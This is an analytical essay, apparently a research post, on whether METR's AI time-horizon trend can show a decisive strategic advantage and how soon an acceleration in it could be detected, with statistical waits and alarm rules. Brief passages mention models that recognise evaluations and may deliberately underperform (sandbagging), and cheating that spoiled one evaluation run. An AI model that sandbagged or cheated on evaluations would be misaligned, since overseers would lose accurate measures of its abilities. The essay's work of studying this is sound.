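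The speedrun is a single contest, and the comparison depends on an assumed wage. The speedrun also measures only improvements to an existing program, whereas the largest gains in AI research may come from choosing a new direction. But METR could repeat the comparison on other research problems as new models appear. A rise in the budget at which people overtake agents, from thousands of dollars to millions, would be much better evidence of stronger feedback than another doubling of the task horizon.

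## Whether the trend can tell a decisive advantage from gradual progress

METR's trend line tracks the best models at each date and doesn't show how far behind everyone else is. But whether a capability is decisive also depends on rivals' progress and defences. For example, a country whose agents can do tasks that take a person a month gains little power over a neighbour whose agents can do the same.

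### What each view predicts

Much of the vocabulary of the superweapon view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom's argument for a single winner depends mostly on speed. In past races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the satellite, the second country usually succeeded a few months or years after the first. If AI went from roughly human ability to something far greater within days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started, but if this took decades, several projects would probably make the transition at around the same time.

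Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND raised a similar worry in his testimony to the US Senate, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. He also warned about "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). But the paper behind the testimony, by Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd, points out that new technology has rarely produced such weapons, and that how well institutions adopt a technology has usually mattered more than who had it first.

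In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would wait for a wonder weapon to appear. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States can already threaten an AI project with cyberattacks and other sabotage, which may discourage everyone from attempting a project that would upset the balance of power. They contrast this with earlier calls for one side to seize a "strategic monopoly".

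Being first matters less on the general-purpose view. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading new technology throughout their economies. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding credits its large supply of mechanical engineers, who brought new machine methods to many industries.

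Narayanan and Kapoor restate their version in a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They think benefits and risks come from deploying AI rather than developing it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the systems. They believe this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, so a faster rise in task horizons alone wouldn't change their minds.

Task horizons could follow the same steady upward curve whether AI is a potential superweapon or a general-purpose technology. In the first case, the balance of power would change abruptly once agents could do some crucial job, such as running AI research or breaking into almost any network. In the second, firms and armies would slowly reorganise around AI as horizons rose. The two views differ on what happens after agents gain an ability, and METR does not measure that.

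Smooth trends have led both to abrupt thresholds and to gradual progress. In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The neutron measurements changed smoothly from layer to layer, and the team could calculate in advance which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining because they had a theory of where the threshold was. Nobody has such a theory for AI. The number of transistors on a leading computer chip also followed a smooth trend, doubling about every two years for decades. Computers transformed economies and armed forces, but no country could use them to dictate terms to all the others.

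Another year of steady growth should therefore change people's minds only a little. Suppose a planner gives the superweapon view a 20% chance of being right. She thinks horizons have an 80% chance of growing at the same pace for another year if that view is right, and a 60% chance if it is wrong. She should then raise her 20% to 25% if the pace holds and lower it to about 11% if it doesn't. These probabilities are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as both views make continued growth fairly likely.

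Slow adoption so far is also weak evidence of gradual progress. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that it is used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures predate today's coding agents. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being like past technologies. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* recommends comparing strategies across several possible futures, since nobody can know which one is coming.

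### How much longer the leader's horizon is

A lead in months can be converted into a ratio of horizons. Suppose the follower reaches every horizon L months after the leader, and both double their horizons every d months. Then

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(L/d)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported, a four-month lead makes the leader's horizon about 2.2 times as long as the follower's (2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2).

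Estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary. Mozilla put it at four months for models that anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from Epoch AI, and adds two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. It also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

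The table shows the ratio for each of these leads at three doubling times: the 89 days that METR calculated for models since 2024, the recent 3.6 months and the long-run seven months.

| Lead | Basis | 89 days | 3.6 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Mozilla | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | Epoch AI's average | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | The same, with unreleased models | 8.4 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
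| 13 months | Expected without distillation | 22 | 12 | 3.6 |

The ratios are rough, because the leads mostly come from benchmark scores rather than from horizons.

If the doubling time is constant, a constant lead in months gives a constant ratio between horizons, however long they become. With a ratio of 2.2, the follower is at 28 minutes when the leader reaches an hour, and at about 77 hours when the leader reaches a working month. The gap grows from half an hour to 90 hours only because both horizons are longer. If horizons doubled every month, however, a four-month lead would mean a ratio of 16. The possibility that AI speeds up AI research therefore matters a lot for the superweapon view, because a follower could stay four months behind and still end up in a much weaker position.

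On tasks like METR's, a ratio of 2.2 is only a modest advantage, and a state would be very unlikely to start a war over it. On a task that the leader's agent completes half the time, the follower's agent would succeed about 39% of the time if both success curves were as shallow as that of Claude Opus 4.5, or 22% if the hazard were constant. On a task that the leader's agent completes 99% of the time, the follower's agent would succeed about 98% of the time under either assumption.

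These percentages average over many tasks, and success rates on a single target may differ much more between models. In AISI's hardest cyber range, one model never succeeded and another, released a few months later, always did. If a rival's important systems all had a weak point that only the newest model could exploit, a four-month lead could matter far more than the ratio suggests. The ratio also doesn't measure how many agents each side can run. With 16 times the computing power, the leader could run about 16 times as many copies of a similar model, which might matter more than a horizon twice as long.

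### The same gain on two scales

Horizons make some improvements look much larger than error rates do. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain why with a simple model from Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent has the same chance e of a fatal mistake at each one, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing the whole task is then

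(1 − e)^n

The 50% horizon is the n at which this equals one half:

n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps. If it cuts its error rate to 0.5%, its horizon doubles to 138. Someone who looks at single steps sees the success rate rise from 99% to 99.5%, which is hardly noticeable. How much the improvement matters in practice depends on the length of the job:

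| Steps in the task | Success with 1% errors | Success with 0.5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% |

This is the constant-hazard model with steps in place of minutes, so the same doubts apply. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes doesn't fit the model well.

The model explains why horizons can grow exponentially, but not why they have grown so fast. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law for language models, halving the error rate, and so doubling the horizon, takes roughly 90 times as much computing power for training. A horizon that grows tenfold in a year doubles more than three times, which would require about three million times as much computing power. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms and chips, grows only about elevenfold a year. Most of the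 recent growth in horizons must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out, such as reinforcement learning.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice of scale with two programmers. One checks her agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so she gains little from a better agent once agents are almost always right over that span. The other wants to leave his agent alone for as long as possible, so he benefits from every improvement.

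They then compare a leading developer, whose spending on computing power grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget that benefits only from cheaper chips and shared improvements in algorithms. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with a maximum, such as a success rate, is meek. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is computing power. Log(log C) rises by the same amount each time C is squared. Horizons grow much faster than that, so they are mighty.

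In the worked example, the two developers start level at the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run rate, and the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. By 2033, the leader's horizon would be about 200 times as long as the follower's. Yet on one-hour tasks, the leader would succeed more than 99.9% of the time and the follower about 97%. Someone could use the first comparison to argue that the follower is hopelessly behind and the second to argue that it has caught up.

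The follower in this example would be four and a half years behind after ten years. Chinese companies have stayed within about half a year to a year of the leaders because, unlike the follower, they don't have fixed budgets and they learn from American models.

### Which scale matters between states

On a job of fixed difficulty, the leader's advantage lasts until the follower can do the job too, perhaps seven months later. Once an agent can break into a certain unpatched network, for example, a better agent adds little. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips can only delay a rival in such cases. They also point out that a gap on a scale with a maximum usually widens before it narrows. A temporary advantage can still be decisive if the leader uses it before the follower catches up.

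When AI systems compete directly, their relative strength always matters. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program is useful only against other programs. In one model of such contests, each player's chance of winning equals its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If strength rose in proportion to the horizon, an agent with a horizon 2.2 times as long would win about 68% of the time. Nobody has shown that this holds in a cyberwar, and the advantage could be much larger or smaller.

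Some goals require only one success. In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Lewis gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, for which any success rate above zero could be transformative and further improvement would matter much less. If the same is true of inventing a new weapon, a leader whose agents succeed once in a thousand attempts could run them thousands of times. It might get the weapon while its agents' 50% horizon was still far too short for the task.

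For a government considering a first strike on another state, the right measure is therefore the probability that the whole operation would succeed against the rival's actual defences, not the error rate or the horizon. That probability can't exceed 100%, and the rival's own progress can lower it by improving those defences. A planner can't calculate it from METR's chart, because it depends on the particular target and who is defending it.

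### Defence, secrecy and deployment

A small lead is most dangerous if the leader can use it before the defender responds. But the defender can patch its systems with an older model, and may be able to buy the leader's model. Fogelson and colleagues also note that one model might be better at finding weaknesses and another at repairing them, so a lead on a general benchmark doesn't show which side would gain. A state with nuclear missiles on submarines could still retaliate against a rival whose agents had horizons ten times as long, unless those agents helped the rival find or disable the submarines. And if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about sabotage, a state could set back a rival's AI project without comparable AI of its own.

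Secrecy helps the leader because defenders can't patch weaknesses that only an unreleased model has found, and followers can't imitate that model. ChinaTalk compares followers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. American companies have started to make their released models harder to imitate too. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new measures have cut the data people harvest for distillation by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But anyone who uses a coding agent can still see its actions, and a rival can train on them.

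If followers could no longer copy at all, the lead might gradually grow from seven months to about 13. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the leader's horizon would go from about four times the follower's to about 12 times. That would be a large change in relative power, yet the leader's own trend line could look the same.

The speed of deployment determines whether the leader can use its advantage before it disappears. In mid-1946, the United States had only about nine atomic bombs, far too few to impose its will on the Soviet Union. Software is much easier to copy than a bomb. A company that trained Mitre's million programmers could put them to work as soon as it had enough chips, without waiting for customers to reorganise. This seriously weakens the general-purpose view for cyberattack and AI research, which a developer can do mostly on its own computers. The view is more plausible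 for weapons that need factories and military plans that need trained officers, because AI agents can't deploy either on their own.

### Observations that would separate the views better

The gap between the leader's horizon and its followers' is more informative than the leader's horizon alone. Bostrom's argument suggests that this gap should widen, at least as a ratio, as the leader approaches a decisive advantage. If the technology spreads in the ordinary way, the gap should stay roughly constant or shrink. People who track the gap only in months could miss a change, because with a constant seven-month lead, the leader's horizon is 2 times its followers' at the old pace and 3.8 times at the recent one.

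There are some signs that the gap with China is widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could reach nine months. It cites a widely used index of benchmark scores on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. A recent change to the index's method had slightly lowered the Chinese models' position. The article also attributes the gap to tighter chip controls and new protections against distillation, either of which could widen it even if the leader had no self-reinforcing advantage. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, was already claiming a lead of six to nine months.

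Comparisons between American companies with similar access to chips are cleaner. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, and other companies couldn't match it, the gap would grow quickly. If the leader's horizon doubled every 3.6 months and another company's took twice as long, the ratio between them would more than triple in a year. METR could measure both companies on the same tasks, so errors in its estimates of how long those tasks take humans would partly cancel out.

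So far, public models show no such separation. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's best model 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. By Naam's rule of thumb for converting points into horizons, OpenAI's 80% horizon would be about 1.3 times as long as Anthropic's. On software engineering alone, Anthropic's model leads. Both companies have unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or in Anthropic's favor.

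How companies use their best models would be another clue. If AI's main value were in ordinary business, they would want to sell each model quickly. A company that expected an enormous advantage from its own AI research might prefer to keep the model and its chips to itself. Delays alone are weak evidence, because companies also hold models back to test their safety. Much stronger evidence would be a company giving up profitable sales of a model it considered safe to run more copies for its own research.

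Researchers could also directly measure how much a lead helps in cyberattack. AISI could have the newest model attack a network on one of its cyber ranges while a model from seven months earlier defends it with equal computing power, then repeat the test with a 13-month gap. If the older model usually kept the attacker out, a lead of the current size would look far from decisive. If the older model usually failed even after it had time to patch the network, people who expect gradual progress would have to explain what else would stop the leader.

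## Whether a bend in the trend could be detected in time

If AI began to speed up AI research, horizons should start doubling faster and METR's trend line should bend upwards. One model far above the line may just be a lucky measurement, so people watching the chart have to wait for more models to tell whether the slope has changed lastingly, and horizons keep growing while they wait.

### How long a bend takes to show

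A textbook formula gives a rough idea of the wait. The estimates that follow are an original calculation, not METR's, and they treat the old slope and the date of the bend as known. Let s be the scatter, which is how far a typical model lies from the trend line, in doublings. If METR measures m comparable models per month, then T months after the bend the standard error of the new slope is about

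s × √(12 / (m × T³))

doublings per month. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. It shrinks quickly as T grows, because each month adds models and also lengthens the stretch of line that they determine.

Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to two, so the slope rises from 0.25 doublings per month to 0.5. Statisticians usually take a difference seriously once it reaches about two standard errors. With one model per month and a scatter of one doubling, the change in slope reaches that threshold after about nine months, when the horizon is about 24 times as long as it was at the bend. With a scatter of half a doubling, it takes about six months, and the horizon grows about sevenfold in that time.

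Even these waits are optimistic, because random error is as likely to make the new slope look too shallow as too steep. After nine months in the first case, a watcher has only a 50% chance of seeing a difference of two standard errors. An 80% chance requires almost 12 months, by which time the horizon has grown about 55-fold.

Both values of the scatter are realistic. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 is 170 to 729 minutes, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.5 doublings. The standard error was about 0.9 doublings on the old suite, which had fewer long tasks, and the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 also implies about 0.9. So the scatter is probably around half a doubling while the suite has plenty of hard tasks, and closer to one doubling when models approach the limit of what the suite can measure.

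These intervals can overstate how far models scatter around the trend line, because models that take the same test share much of the error from METR's choice of tasks, and a shared error doesn't scatter them. The intervals can also understate the scatter, because they leave out real differences between companies' models. We can measure the scatter more directly by fitting a line to the seven TH1.1 horizons that METR published next to the old ones. The models typically lie about 0.6 doublings from that line. The five models from 2025 lie only about 0.3 doublings from a line fitted to them alone, though a fit to only five points can understate the scatter.

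One model per month is also about right, since METR's log lists about a dozen models added from leading American companies in the year to May 2026. But many of them set no record, and if only half were useful, the nine-month wait would grow to nearly 12 months. METR would need eight times as many models to halve the wait.

Analysts could shorten the waits from nine months to six, and from six to under four, by assuming that the new trend line starts exactly where the old one ended. But if horizons jumped once and then grew at the old pace, the analysts would mistake the jump for faster growth, a serious error for anyone who wants to know whether progress will keep accelerating.

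### Balancing delay against false alarms

A planner can get an earlier warning by accepting weaker evidence. The table shows how long it takes to detect the same bend, a drop in doubling time from four months to two, at three evidence thresholds. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a single test indicates an upward bend when the trend has not changed.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Wait and growth, scatter of 1 | Wait and growth, scatter of 0.5 |
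|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 16% | 6 months, 7-fold | 4 months, 4-fold |
| 2 standard errors | 2.3% | 9 months, 24-fold | 6 months, 7-fold |
| 3 standard errors | 0.1% | 12 months, 64-fold | 8 months, 14-fold |

The best threshold depends on how people would respond to an alarm. A false alarm that leads METR to test a few more models does little harm, so a threshold of one standard error may be enough. A government that would respond by halting a national industry or sabotaging a rival's data centre should require a much higher threshold.

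The real false-alarm rate is higher than the table suggests, because people look at the chart more than once. Ten independent tests at two standard errors have a 21% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Monthly tests overlap, so they add less risk than independent ones, but watchers also raise the risk by switching between the 50% and 80% horizons, or between one company's models and everyone's.

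An analyst who chooses the date of the bend after seeing the data is more likely to mistake noise for a real change, because any noisy trend has a point where it seems to turn. A standard correction in econometrics raises the threshold from about two standard errors to about three if the break could be almost anywhere in the middle of the data. In the example with a scatter of one, the analyst would therefore need a year instead of nine months to detect the bend. Searching for the date also tends to exaggerate the size of the bend, because it favours the date at which chance has made the change look largest.

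People sometimes react to a single data point. Five days after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood as having gone "from feverish to panicked". Extending METR's trend since 2023 from Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of just under eight hours for a model released ten weeks later, as Opus 4.6 was. METR's estimate of 12 hours was about 0.6 doublings higher, which is less than one standard error. AI was improving fast, but this estimate was little evidence that the pace had changed.

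### How long people took to notice the 2024 acceleration

The trend seems to have bent once already, in 2024. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of it in March 2025 but had too few recent models to be confident.

By 20 August 2025, with more data, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But he thought a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth close to the old rate, could also explain the data. Progress had also fallen short of the jump he had thought possible. Although he had measured the acceleration fairly well, he moved his forecast later, and the subtitle of his post on Redwood Research's blog is "AGI before 2029 now seems substantially less likely".

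METR's next revision made the acceleration much clearer, largely because the tasks had changed. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 overlapped with the interval for the full period on TH1.0, but was entirely below it on TH1.1. In January 2026, METR wrote that growth during 2025 had been consistent with historical trends and that the new trend looked "a little different", but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* called the faster growth the most relevant news in the update. It put the growth at about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024.

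Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the index's growth at about eight points per year before the acceleration and 15 after it. It also reports that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Those scores help determine the earlier growth rate, so the 90% figure is uncertain too.

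In April 2026, Epoch AI published a stricter test, which compared eight kinds of curve on each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. One was a line with at most one break, included only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data, used it to predict later scores, and repeated this as each new result was added. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This guards against hindsight much better than fitting a line to all the data, because the scores used to judge a curve were not used to fit it.

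A single straight line did poorly on the capabilities index, METR's horizon and the maths benchmarks, but it did best on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may be why recent training has helped less there. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a break. On the other three measures, several accelerating curves did almost equally well, and Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

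If METR's trend bent in October 2024, about 15 months passed before the January 2026 update and 18 before Epoch AI's test. The formula gives a similar wait of about 15 months for a 40% acceleration from a seven-month doubling time, assuming a scatter of half a doubling and one model per month. The match is partly luck, since METR measured fewer than one record-setting model per month. But it suggests that people were slow mainly because they had little evidence, not because they were careless.

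People took even longer to accept that the trend had bent. In late February 2026, Coast FM still gave the doubling time as roughly seven months. In early April, Lee assumed a doubling time of six or seven months and estimated that AI would complete week-long tasks some time in 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that September, and it could reportedly already complete such tasks.

It is still unclear how much of the 2024 bend was real. In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Lewis suggests that the index and the horizon may share a measurement artefact, so their agreement may not independently confirm the bend. The flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve could also account for part of the bend in the horizon.

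### From a trained model to a published number

The formula assumes that METR has a number for each model as soon as it exists, but the first delay comes before release. Rodriguez notes that METR's investigators had scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. METR publishes a horizon only once the model is public, even if it tested the model earlier, so the chart can be several months behind the best AI a company is already using.

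Testing then takes at least one to two weeks. METR launches about 1,000 runs, which would take about a day if everything worked. But the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check for cheating. The delay varies widely. METR's log shows that it added GPT-5 in the week of the model's release, but did not add Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, until 3 February 2026. In August 2026, METR still had no published horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Each missing model lowers m and lengthens the wait for a clear slope.

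Measurement can stop altogether when a suite has too few hard tasks. Opus 4.6 was close to the ceiling of TH1.1 about three weeks after METR introduced the suite, and on 8 May 2026 METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. It published no robust new horizon until Kinniment and colleagues' update on 20 November, because cheating had spoiled the June attempt with GPT-5.6 Sol. During that gap of more than six months, horizons would have grown about 3.5-fold at the recent pace, or ninefold if they had been doubling every two months.

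This gap need not delay every warning by six months, because a new suite lets METR test several models at once and fill in the missing part of the trend. But any evidence that would have become clear in June was not available until November.

Models may also behave differently when tested. Some recent models remark in their written reasoning that they seem to be in an evaluation, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. If every model hid half of its horizon, the chart would be one doubling too low but have the right slope. A greater danger is that only the newest models hold back, because the line would then flatten just as their real abilities were pulling away from those of earlier models. A company may also give METR's agents less computing power than its own staff use. In Zvi's account, the forecaster Peter Wildeford makes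 this point about public users, who can spend far less on running a model than its developer can.

### Whether enough time would remain

These delays make the wait much longer than the formula alone gives. In a favourable case, the bend takes six months to show, companies hold back models for two months and METR tests them in two weeks, a total of about eight months. In an unfavourable case, the scatter is one doubling, companies hold back models for four months and publication takes 11 weeks. The total is then about 16 months, even without a gap like the one in 2026.

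The next table compares these delays with the time left before agents reach horizons at which they might be able to run much of AI research. In the table's scenario, the doubling time falls from four months to two when the best models reach a horizon of 40 hours.

| Horizon | Reached after the bend | If people notice after 8 months | If people notice after 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one working month) | 4 months | 4 months too late | 12 months too late |
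| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 11 months | 3 months left | 5 months too late |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 14 months | 6 months left | 2 months too late |

Three to six months might be enough for a company to secure its models or for a government to send in inspectors, but it is very little time to build data centres or negotiate a treaty. In the unfavourable case, the warning is useless at all three thresholds.

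An acceleration that starts gradually is easier to miss at first. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. After a year, it is only about half a doubling above the steady trend, which is no more than the ordinary scatter of a single model. After 18 months, it is about 1.6 doublings above, and a watcher would probably notice. That would leave 18 months, which is more warning than the sudden bend in the table allows.

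Some people think there is less time than any of these calculations allow. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier. If he is right, either event could happen before METR's chart showed a bend that began that month. In the same article, Cotra says the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence.

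### Ways to detect a bend sooner

METR or a government could set an alarm rule before the next models arrive. The rule would specify the task suite, the models that count, the expected trend line, the size of deviation that triggers an alarm, and the response to an alarm. Fixing these choices in advance would keep people from searching for a dramatic breakpoint or explaining away a result they dislike.

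Factories use a rule of this kind, called a cumulative sum chart, to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Applied to horizons, it would work as follows:

1. Measure how far each new model is above the expected line and divide by the scatter.
2. Subtract one half, and add the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when it reaches four.

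This alarm responds to accumulated drift, so a single lucky measurement rarely triggers it. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, an average run of monthly models would trigger the alarm in the fifth month if measurements scattered by half a doubling, or in the eighth if they scattered by one. With independent errors and no real change, false alarms would be about 336 monthly readings apart on average, or 28 years. That figure is too optimistic in practice because it assumes that the expected trend line is exactly right. A one-off jump would also trigger the alarm, so the first response should be to examine the results more closely.

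Anthropic has already set a threshold, which according to Rodriguez is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Such a rule also has to specify how certain the evidence must be. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, but its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well above it. According to Zvi, Cotra thinks METR's report and Anthropic's policy suggest that the company has already crossed the threshold. Using the top of the interval would trigger early and often false alarms, while using the bottom could let the company cross the threshold long before it has to act.

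METR could also prepare harder tasks before they are needed. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. That range is 1.3 doublings wide, or more than four months of progress at the recent pace. Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays at least $50 an hour. Four attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000, which is little compared with what AI companies spend. Finding experienced programmers who can leave their jobs for several weeks is probably harder, so METR would have to begin recruiting while the current suite still seemed difficult enough.

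New tasks can create a false bend, as the change to TH1.1 showed. To prevent this, METR should run old and new models on both task suites for a while. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. AI companies could help by keeping old models available to evaluators.

Testing internal models would remove the delay before release. If METR could test each model when a company finished training it, detecting a bend would take a little over six months in the favourable case instead of eight, leaving about five months before a 2,000-hour horizon. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Anthropic can decide how long this access lasts, and access doesn't guarantee prompt or full publication. METR published its redacted assessment of Anthropic 13 months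 after the change it dates to October 2025.

Companies can publish some internal figures much faster than task horizons. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents per day in October, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth per day, more than double the September figure. A sudden rise in such spending could be an early sign that agents have become more useful for research, but it could equally reflect wasteful use or a new way of running many agents at once. It is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as an alarm.

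OpenAI also proposes that companies compare how well their models predict text at the end of pretraining. Zvi notes that OpenAI included its next internal model, which gave outsiders some evidence of progress before release. The measure doesn't require anyone to write harder tasks, but differences in data and in how models split up text make it hard to compare companies. It also would not have shown the last acceleration, which at OpenAI came mostly from later stages of training.

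A capabilities index is probably the best check on the horizon trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single benchmark can't rank models that all score 0% or all score 100%. Models now pass through the useful middle range so quickly that no one benchmark shows whether progress is speeding up. The paper's framework combines many benchmarks, so new tests can replace old ones.

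The index may be somewhat less noisy than horizons. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. The standard error is about 1.7 points, or around six weeks of progress at 15 points per year. For a horizon, a standard error of half a doubling is nearly eight weeks of progress, and near the suite's ceiling the error can be more than three months. An index can also keep producing scores while METR has no usable tasks, as it did in the summer of 2026.

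Agreement between the two is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly test programming and maths. A bend that also appeared in work that people have to grade would be more convincing, but METR's grades for such work are still too coarse to estimate a slope.

### When the line seems to flatten

The same standards should apply to a slowdown. If the doubling time rises from four months to eight, the slope falls by 0.125 doublings per month, half the change in the earlier example. The change then takes about nine months to reach two standard errors if the scatter is half a doubling, and almost 15 months if it is one doubling. The delay is less dangerous because horizons grow only two- to four-fold in the meantime. But a planner who mistakes a few disappointing models for a lasting slowdown may stop preparing.

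Several of the delays can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. If companies keep their best models private, the public trend flattens while internal progress continues. The trend also appears to flatten if models reach the ceiling of a task suite and people read the resulting lower bounds as estimates. After GPT-5, Greenblatt had reasonable grounds for lowering his forecast, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 brought two large increases in the measured horizon within six months.

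Naam bases his case for slow growth in real work partly on OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026. On data like METR's, with a scatter of half a doubling and one model per month, the standard error of the growth rate after four months is about 0.22 doublings per month. That is almost as large as the normal growth rate of 0.25, so four months of such data couldn't distinguish steady progress from none. OpenAI's figures come from many more tasks, so chance is a smaller problem, but changes in what researchers delegate could still produce a slowdown of that size. A planner should wait for several more months of data on the same mix of tasks before treating the slowdown as a lasting bend.
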